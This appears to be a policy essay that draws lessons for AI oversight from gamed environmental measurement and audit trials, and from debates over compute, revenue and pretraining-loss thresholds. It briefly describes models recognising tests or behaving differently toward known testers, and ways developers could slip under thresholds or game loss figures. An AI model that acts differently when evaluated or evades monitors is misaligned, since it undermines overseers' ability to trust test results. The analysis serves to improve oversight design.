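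The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and found that the problem remained. The company admitted the deception only in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 models. By then about 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software, including about 480,000 in the United States.

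The public learned of the cheating seven years after the first sale. Nearly five years passed before anyone took the road measurements, and more than two more before the regulator acted on them. A portable instrument was enough to discover the cheating, but it took a regulator with power over the company's sales to get an explanation.

Two Volkswagens were enough for the road tests because the gap was so large, but Zou needed more than a thousand stations to find a gap of 1.6%. With only a few major AI models a year to compare, an outside measurement is likely to catch only large deceptions.

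### Credits for destroying waste gas

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas with a very strong warming effect. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23. Destroying a tonne was cheap and earned 11,700 credits. The scheme's designers saw that factories might make extra waste gas just to destroy it. They used each factory's records from 2000 to 2004 to limit the amount of refrigerant production and the ratio of waste gas to refrigerant that could count towards credits.

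Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less waste gas in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, gave the details in *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request to change the rules that drew on 163 monitoring reports. Most factories kept their waste at or just above the proportion that earned the most credits. Two had periods in which they had already used up their allowance, and both produced much less waste then. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its annual limit. It then slowed down or stopped, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

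No outsider measured the gas in this case. The factories' own reports showed the pattern because they covered periods when a high reading earned no credits. The evidence on waste is thin, since only two factories had such periods. The World Bank, which supported some of the projects, disputed the charge, arguing that factories outside the scheme were less efficient and that credits did not bring in more money than the refrigerant, according to Eco-Business' *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants*.

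Later events in Russia support the charge, because limits there had evidently been restraining production of waste gases. Three projects under a related scheme dropped their limits in 2011 and increased production of HFC-23 and SF6 to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, which reports a study by Schneider and Kollmuss.

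The scheme as a whole may not have failed, even though individual factories gamed it. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) studied 12 projects in China and Mexico and found that the rules gave too many credits for some reductions and none for others, and that the two errors nearly cancelled out. The United Nations board still suspended the crediting method in 2010 and later cut the credits by two-thirds. Factories kept the old terms until their current crediting periods ended, according to PR Newswire.

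An AI rule could fail in the same way if it rewarded improvement over a baseline that the developer controls. For example, if developers had to show that their safeguards cut a model's score on dangerous tasks by 90%, they would gain from making the score without safeguards as high as possible. A limit on the score with safeguards would avoid this.

### Banned production in the air

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. Governments report their own production, and from 2006 they reported almost none. Scientists therefore expected the gas's concentration in the air to keep falling, even though some was still leaking from old foam insulation.

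Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, measured CFC-11 in air samples from remote stations. Its concentration fell by about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but only half as fast from 2015 to 2017. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000 tonnes, or 25%.

Changes in upper-atmosphere winds could also slow the decline, and Montzka and colleagues estimated that they might explain up to half of the apparent increase. Two other observations pointed to new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, and their simulations did not reproduce this growth with wind changes alone. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 also began to rise and fall together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia, which it had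 not done before 2013. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely source, because leakage would have had to double in 15 years, so the likely source was unreported production.

Matt Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced at least 40% to 60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, using stations in South Korea and Japan that were close enough to catch the plumes. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. They could not locate the rest of the global increase because few other regions had stations near enough.

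The new emissions began around 2013. Scientists announced them in May 2018 and published the location in May 2019. By then emissions were already falling, after China had begun inspecting foam manufacturers. In 2019 they returned to about the level of 2008 to 2012, and two studies confirmed the decline in early 2021. Publicity and inspections seem to have worked quickly, so most of the delay was in detecting the emissions.

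The ozone layer could tolerate that delay. EFCTC, a European industry body with an interest in playing down the problem, put the extra emissions at about 1% of the chlorine in the stratosphere. AI policymakers have less time, because at the doubling time of 4.3 months used earlier, AI time horizons would double about 14 times during a five-year lag.

### What the polluter could not control

The CFC-11 producers could falsify their reports, but they could not recover the gas once it had escaped. It stays in the air for decades and spreads around the world, and anyone with the right instrument can measure it. A Chinese mayor could tamper with a ground monitor, but satellites could still detect the haze. In both cases the evidence was a by-product of the pollution, so the only reliable way to remove the evidence was to pollute less.

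Continuous measurement makes temporary good behaviour less useful, as daily averages do for banks. It did not prevent false readings in Linfen, where the monitors ran all day. It also fails if the operator can switch the instrument off, as in Jersey City. Measuring on random dates would deter some gaming at lower cost, though the EPA chose fixed dates partly because random ones were harder to administer.

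The people whose measurements exposed these cases had nothing to gain from low readings. The scientists who sampled CFC-11 did not work for the foam industry, and nobody designed the satellites to catch American counties. The six Chinese maintenance firms were independent at first, but the cities they monitored could offer them work. A regulator therefore needs to control a measurer's sources of income for as long as the measuring lasts. An AI testing company that hopes to sell developers other services would have the same conflict of interest as the Chinese firms.

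### Physical traces of AI

Training a frontier model leaves traces too. If 100,000 chips each draw a little over a kilowatt including cooling, they use more than 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes. The buildings and their cooling equipment are visible from above, the electricity company meters the supply, and the chip manufacturer knows how many chips it sold. A developer would struggle to hide an operation of that size from both companies and anyone looking from above. Chip sellers and electricity companies profit from the developer's business, so a regulator would do well to compare several sources.

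These traces show how much computing a company could do, but little about how it used that capacity, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. Training and serving tend to use power in different patterns, but a developer could blur the difference by doing both in one building. Even an exact record of the computation used in training would not show the model's ability.

Testing the public behaviour of released models is closer to a road test. Outsiders can choose when to test a model, and they can buy access through ordinary accounts so that the developer cannot easily identify them. Otherwise, a developer could make the model respond differently to known testers, much as Volkswagen's software changed a car's emissions during tests. Some models can also recognise a test without the developer's help. If the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy and test it again years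 later with better methods, as scientists can with a stored air sample.

Outside testers usually see a hosted model with its safeguards on. If it refuses dangerous questions, they learn something about the risk to the public but not what the model could do for someone who stole the weights. Their testing also starts only at release, which is too late for a model with public weights.

### Where the comparison fails

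CFC-11 itself damages the ozone layer, so measuring it in the air detects the harmful substance directly. In AI, the evidence outsiders can observe is mostly about inputs, such as electricity use, and a dangerous ability may leave no physical sign. Someone can copy a model's weights in hours, and the copy uses no extra electricity until somebody runs it.

The scientists also knew what CFC-11 emissions to expect if producers were following the rules. Legal production was near zero, so even a modest rise in emissions was suspicious. Companies are legally building more data centres and running more AI models, however, so another 100 megawatts of electricity demand breaks no rule. If large training runs were banned, any large unexplained load would be a warning. Physical traces such as power use would therefore be more useful for enforcing such a ban than for showing that a permitted model had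 crossed a capability threshold.

The hardest case is a model that a developer uses only internally. Outsiders could test Volkswagen's cars on public roads without the company's permission, and could sample the air in Hawaii without a foam factory's. They can test an internal model only if the developer lets them or the law requires it to, and even then the developer may control which version they see.

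## Field trials of audits and inspections

When outsiders need a company's permission to measure something, the company usually chooses and pays them. The studies of banks and polluters described so far cannot show what would happen if someone else chose and paid them, because they mostly compare firms that also differ in other ways. Environmental regulators in India and Norway have taken part in randomised trials, which assign firms to a new arrangement by chance. Any later difference between the groups comes from either the arrangement or luck, and researchers can calculate how likely luck alone is to produce a difference that large.

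### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution, and send their report to the plant and the state regulator.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, and the regulator hardly used them, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and a proper one would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant,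 the most common type, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had engineers repeat auditors' measurements at the same points in the same plants. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Some plants were also much cleaner than their audits showed, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a reading just below the limit than to take a proper sample.

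### Changing who chose and paid the auditor

The trial covered 473 plants around two large cities. About half stayed under the ordinary system. For the others, Duflo and colleagues changed four things over two years:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
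3. Engineers from technical colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, usually within two weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
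| Particle readings that engineers found in that range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many plants as narrowly passing. Audit firms that worked for both groups of plants at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the reform, so the improvement did not come only from better firms taking over the work. Most of the bias in Gujarat disappeared when the incentives changed, although psychologists had argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

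About six months after the last audit, plants under the reform also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). A few very dirty plants among the other plants account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

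The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, and they were also the most likely to be punished if an audit report was honest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant's pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was over the limit but less than 1.5 times it. A plant just above the limit therefore had little reason to cut pollution, even if its auditor told the truth.

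### Four changes in one package

Every plant under the reform got the whole package because there were too few plants to test the parts separately, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. The best evidence on a single part is for pay for accuracy, which started a year later than the rest. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when it began, but something else may have changed at the same time.

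Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with repeat checks. And an assigned auditor cannot measure properly if the fee doesn't cover the cost. This argument is plausible, but the trial did not show it. A government that adopted only a central pool could not expect the 80% reduction from this evidence.

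Two years may also have been too short for the reform's weaknesses to appear. The engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors, as Chinese cities later won over the firms that ran their air monitors.

### Why extra inspections changed little

Gujarat's regulator also sends out its own inspectors. In a trial that ran alongside the audit reform, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Compliance rose only slightly.

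The extra visits probably had little effect because they went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times a year. The extra visits, which were assigned at random, found fewer of the extreme violators that the regulator punished severely. In simulations, inspections reduced pollution three times as much when the regulator chose the plants as when they were chosen at random. That factor depends on the assumptions of an economic model, while the trial directly measured the weak effect of the extra visits. The regulator still had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring would have helped it choose which plants to inspect.

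Targeting matters in Gujarat because the regulator oversees about 20,000 plants. An AI regulator could inspect every frontier developer, but it would face difficult choices about which model to examine, which tests to use, and when to inspect. It could use its judgement to choose the model and tests, and pick the date at random.

### Self-reports and visits in Norway

Norway's environmental agency compared what firms reported about themselves with what its inspectors found. In 2007 it began checking whether about 2,000 importers of manufactured goods from Asia complied with a rule on hazardous substances that it had hardly enforced before. It randomly assigned firms either to fill in an audit form themselves or to have an official visit and fill in the same form.

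Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, analysed 534 of these audits. Officials found at least one violation in 54% of the firms they visited, but only 30% of the self-audits revealed one. Because chance decided which firms got a visit, the two groups should have had about the same number of violators, so self-audits missed roughly four in nine of the violators that a visit would have caught. Some firms may have misunderstood the rules rather than hidden violations, but a signpost based on self-reports would read too low in either case.

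Audits also reduced later violations. Of the firms audited the year before, 26% had a violation, compared with 41% of the others. A visit reduced the violation rate by 28 percentage points and a self-audit by 12, so self-audits seem to have helped even though firms filled in the forms too generously.

Announcing more audits had no detectable effect. The agency sent a random group of firms a letter saying that it would audit more often. These firms had slightly more violations than the rest, but the difference could be due to chance. Telle suggests that firms were waiting to be caught, because the agency normally responded to a first violation with a warning. When the first penalty is only a warning, the condition for honest self-reporting almost never holds, and a firm may prefer not to learn what the rules require.

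### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

Frontier developers are in much the same position as Gujarat's plants before the reform, except that the main American state laws do not require them to have an independent audit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate". New York's RAISE Act requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* points out that the act does not require an independent assessment, set qualifications for assessors, or require that regulators see the results.

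The developer can therefore decide whether to bring in an evaluator, which one, and on what terms. Fees and contracts are mostly private, so outsiders cannot compare the price of an evaluation with the cost of doing it properly. In Gujarat, that comparison cast doubt on the audits.

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53 (2025), has no robust requirement for outside verification. One version of the bill that legislators considered that year would have made companies take part in third-party audits, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California pushes AI regulation as experts reveal looming dangers*. The advocacy group ARI criticises this omission in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable, describing a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the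 evidence, while government bodies check the claims. It too concludes that California must strengthen its system of outside evaluation.

In September 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the laws cover. The laws define these audits as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit could confirm that a developer followed its testing procedure without establishing what the model can do.

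These laws deal with who is qualified to audit. Gujarat had certified its auditors for years, yet 29% of their readings were still false reports of compliance. California's proposed Assure Act would go further by placing third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies and extending the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Auditors who work inside a company see more than visitors do, but they also get closer to the people they examine. The Gujarat results suggest that the bill's effect will depend heavily on who appoints these auditors, who pays them, and whether anyone repeats their work.

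At the federal level, OpenAI has called for "mandatory, capability-based" requirements, and the Future of Life Institute's template bill would require independent testing before use. A legal duty would prevent developers from skipping the test. But it would not be enough by itself, because Gujarat's plants had been under such a duty for more than a decade when the trial began.

### Copying the Gujarat reform

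A government could charge frontier developers a levy, use it to pay evaluators at a fixed rate, and decide which evaluators to assign to each developer. Assignments might last two or three years, because evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments of this kind for financial auditors, who also need time to learn about a company.

The small number of developers makes this reform more valuable but harder to run. An evaluator with only five possible clients has a strong reason not to offend any of them, so it matters a great deal that the client does not control the fee. Duflo and colleagues point out that American financial auditing and credit rating did not stay reliable even though both were very concentrated. They accept that concentration can help, as some economists would expect, because an auditor's reputation is worth more in a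 concentrated market and gives it a reason to be accurate.

AI evaluators are also scarce, whereas 42 audit firms took part in the first year of the Gujarat trial. If only four organisations can competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a developer can stay on good terms with all four by offering consulting work or jobs. Choosing among them at random then achieves little unless the rules forbid such offers. The people who repeat the tests should also come from outside this group. In Gujarat, the engineers who did this came from colleges that could not audit the plants in the trial, so they had no future clients to please.

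An auditor in Gujarat could take a sample from the chimney, but an AI evaluator depends on the developer for the model, the right version of it, and enough time to work. A developer that cannot dismiss its evaluator can still limit it to three days and an interface with the safeguards switched on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". A law based on the Gujarat model would have to specify this access in advance, because a developer that negotiates access separately for each audit regains much of the control it lost when it could no longer choose the auditor or set the fee.

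Paying for accuracy is the hardest part of the Gujarat trial to copy. Auditors and engineers there used the same equipment and procedures, so a large and consistent gap between their readings suggested that the auditor was at fault. AI evaluators have no such shared standard, and two honest teams can get different results from the same model because one tried harder to elicit its capabilities. If pay depended on agreement with a second team, evaluators would learn to run the most predictable test instead of the most searching one. The second team could repeat the first team's exact procedure on a stored copy of the model, which would expose invented or selectively reported results but not a weak test.

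Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist David Rahman, in which the authority secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a regulator could give evaluators a model with a dangerous ability that its makers had hidden, and pay a bonus to those who found it. This would test the evaluators without anyone needing to know the true abilities of a commercial model. However, the evaluators would have to be unable to tell the planted model from a real one, which may be difficult to arrange when so few frontier models exist.

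## Compute, company size and pretraining loss as AI triggers

Legislators have mostly avoided the problem of finding reliable evaluators by choosing thresholds that don't require testing what a model can do. The main AI laws apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and some add a company revenue threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed pretraining loss as another measure, which developers already track during training. All of these are easier to measure than a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, but they are less directly related to the danger.

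### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union set its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the AI Act presumes a general-purpose model above this threshold matches the most advanced ones, and that the developer must notify the authorities within two weeks. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its most serious risks and protect it from theft, among other duties. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold.

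California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a safety framework and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in its amended form in March 2026, uses the same compute threshold and revenue test. The European compute threshold is a tenth as high, at 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. Far fewer were above 10^26.

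The developer calculates the figure. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter (an adjustable weight in the model) per token (a short piece of text) in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones. Outsiders rarely know the number of parameters or tokens, so they have to estimate from the hardware. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 58 days, perform about 10^26 operations. At 35% of full speed, the same run stays below the American thresholds.

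Rijo writes that legislators favour compute because it is easy to count and hard to fake. Both are true for someone with the training logs, but outsiders' estimates for 2026 were poor. On 4 December, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people had generally overestimated the company's training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes post-training, and Vladimir Nesov replies there that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

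Customers had been using some of these models for months before anyone outside Anthropic could tell whether the models were above California's threshold. The public found out only because Anthropic chose to disclose it. Developers usually keep these figures secret from competitors.

McCandlish also said that a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models, and that rules relying on it had failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. It believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the change would bring in more of its own models than of theirs. That makes the recommendation more credible than a proposal that would burden only competitors, although a company that already complies with the European rules would give up less by accepting the lower threshold.

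### How a compute figure loses its meaning

A developer can stay below a compute threshold without lying or even trying to avoid the rule. Better algorithms are the most common reason. Suppose they halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP when legislators wrote the law would take

10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

after t months, which is 10^25 after about 27 months. The law would have become ten times more lenient without anyone amending it.

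Legislators could lower the threshold on a schedule, in this example by about 65% a year. But they would need to know how fast algorithms are improving, and developers have the best data on that too. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, which would make a schedule based on past years too slow. A falling threshold would also eventually cover universities and small companies whose models pose little danger.

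Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, can keep a released model below a compute threshold. A company might use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model it never releases, then 3 × 10^25 to train a smaller one that learns from it. If only the second run counts, the released model is below the American threshold. If the large model belongs to someone else, the company may never have crossed the threshold.

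Adding the larger model's compute would bring the total to 2.3 × 10^26 and close this gap. But the same rule would also cover a student who fine-tunes a tiny model on a few thousand answers from a frontier model. Counting only the compute used to generate the answers would avoid this, but would greatly understate what the smaller model gained. A workable rule would probably count all of the larger model's compute, but only when the smaller model exceeds some minimum size.

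Developers can also move effort from pretraining to later stages. California's definition covers reinforcement learning, so operations used there still count towards the total, though they may improve a model's abilities more than the same number used in pretraining. Compute that a model uses after release, for example to work on a question for longer, doesn't count as training compute.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws around the world were relying on pretraining scale just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. He cited growing evidence that progress in pretraining might be stalling. OpenAI's data now show pretraining improving rapidly again in 2026, so any stall was temporary. His warning about the laws still applies because the gains from reasoning remain.

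*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several of these techniques as possible legal loopholes. Besides fine-tuning and extra compute at the time of use, its examples include reusing an existing model and expanding a smaller one instead of starting from scratch. A regulator could require developers to report the compute behind every earlier model that contributed to a new one. That would address reuse and expansion, but not better algorithms or extra compute at the time of use.

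### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argue for regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, instead of individual models. A company's duties could then cover its security, its research and the models it uses only internally. The company would still have all these duties if it redesigned a model to use less training compute.

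A revenue test is one way to decide which companies are covered. Auditors and tax authorities already check revenue, so a developer cannot easily misreport it, and actually reducing it is expensive. Some banks held back their growth to stay below $10 billion in assets, but an AI company with $20 billion in revenue would have to give up more than 97% of it to get below a $500 million threshold.

Revenue measures only sales, so a revenue test could miss a new company that raises billions from investors, trains a frontier model and uses it only for its own research. The test also responds slowly, because California uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that earns $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would first count as large in 2028.

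Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger, which would cover a well-funded company before it has customers. But companies can relabel spending more easily than revenue, since the same engineers and chips may serve both research and customers. No company-size test would cover a small firm that adapts someone else's published model, so a government worried about open-weight models would need another rule for those.

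How a law combines its thresholds also affects how easily a company can avoid it. In California and New York, the duties of a large developer apply only to companies above both the compute and the revenue thresholds, so a company can avoid them by staying below either one. If exceeding one threshold were enough, a company would have to stay below both to avoid the duties. A frontier developer with large sales would then remain covered however efficiently it trained its models, and a start-up with no sales would be covered once it trained a large enough model. But the rule would also cover companies with high revenue and no frontier model, so legislators would have to limit the revenue threshold to AI developers.

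### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Developers average this loss over text the model has not seen in training. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A loss of 1.0 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, meaning that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, which is the uncertainty of a coin toss.

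Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that pretraining loss, a simple measure, tracks something fundamental. In his view, modern AI techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text. He attributes new and surprising abilities mainly to better compression, so loss could serve as a shared benchmark even if AI systems take over AI development.

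Pachocki supported the argument by publishing OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a pretraining loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss between about 0.70 and 0.68. He doesn't know what they will be, and he expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well by then.

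Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone for continuing is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The proposal is close to a complete adaptive policy, with a signpost (loss), a trigger, a response (stop) and a condition for continuing. But he does not give numbers for the limits or say who would judge whether a developer had kept to them.

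The limits would have to come soon. Using OpenAI's data on 13 models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 per year since then, roughly seven times faster. Loss would take about three years to fall from 0.76 to the range that Pachocki describes at the earlier rate, but five or six months at the recent rate.

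Under the timing rule, a government that needs six months to respond and thinks the danger starts at a pretraining loss of 0.70 should set its trigger at about 0.78. OpenAI has already passed that level. It may therefore be too late to act before the danger starts, unless the companies can agree on a limit faster than a government could legislate.

The acceleration is somewhat uncertain. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact. Recent models train more on code, which could lower their loss on code without an equal improvement elsewhere. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation, and Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that open-weight models' losses on code, web text and other material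 moved closely together.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows which abilities come with which loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one predicted where on the scale each ability would appear. Loss also has an unknown minimum, because nobody could predict text perfectly, and the same small drop may mean more as models approach it. A limit at 0.70 would be a precaution against general ability, but a government could not use it to check whether its assumption about novices and biological weapons still held.

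### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

First, pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale. The last column gives the public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

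| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score | Epoch AI's capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 is far more capable because OpenAI trained it to reason through problems. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, so a limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but Epoch AI's public scores put the models in the same order, and its confidence intervals for GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap. Among Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

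Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. A trigger that applies when loss falls below a limit would therefore produce few false alarms about general ability, but it could miss many capable models whose loss stays above the limit.

Ivanov estimated how much models improve without a lower pretraining loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their scores on the Epoch index to the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall. At 6.9 points a year, two years of progress would add almost as much as the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

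If the result carries over to closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Developers under a cap would put more money and staff into post-training, which could push the share above 52%. But post-training may eventually stop producing gains without better pretrained models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could probably build still more capable ones despite the cap.

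Kaplan's second objection is that developers can make the figure look worse without weakening the model. They could do this at almost no cost by changing the training set-up, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). In the threshold model, k is then close to zero and the manipulation margin is so large that no adjustment to the limit could compensate.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely than pretraining to make models behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic says that it has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and that flawed ones seem to have contributed to some recent incidents. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also predicts that effort will shift to whatever a rule leaves out. But companies are already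 expanding reinforcement learning without a limit on pretraining, so Kaplan has not shown that the shift would do more harm than the limit prevents. Anthropic also points out that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

Instead of a single limit, Kaplan proposes tracking loss, a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and AI's contribution to AI research. He also wants outside auditors embedded in the companies. Together these would cover much of what loss misses, but every measure except loss depends on elicitation, so the developer's effort during testing would again affect the results.

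### Comparing and gaming loss figures

Different companies' losses are not directly comparable because each developer measures loss on its own text. Kaplan says that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared. Manheim adds in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that loss is an average per token, and Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do.

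Suppose one model splits a 1,000-word article into 1,300 tokens and has a loss of 1.0 per token, for a total loss of 1,300. A second model splits the same article into 1,700 tokens and has a loss of about 0.765 per token. Its total is also about 1,300, so the two models predict the article equally well. But a limit that stops models with a loss below 0.8 per token would stop only the second model.

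The fix is to divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the model, such as the number of characters. If the article has 6,000 characters, both models have a loss of about 0.22 per character. OpenAI employees quickly replied to Manheim that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Manheim complained that a good-faith attempt at a common rule shouldn't leave competitors to explain why it is unfair to them.

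The second company could use the same arithmetic to cheat. If it retrained its model with longer tokens, its reading would rise from 0.765 to 1.0, although the model would predict text equally well. Measuring loss per character would prevent this, but not other tricks. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The first Z in the test would give it an infinite loss, even if it were otherwise extremely capable.

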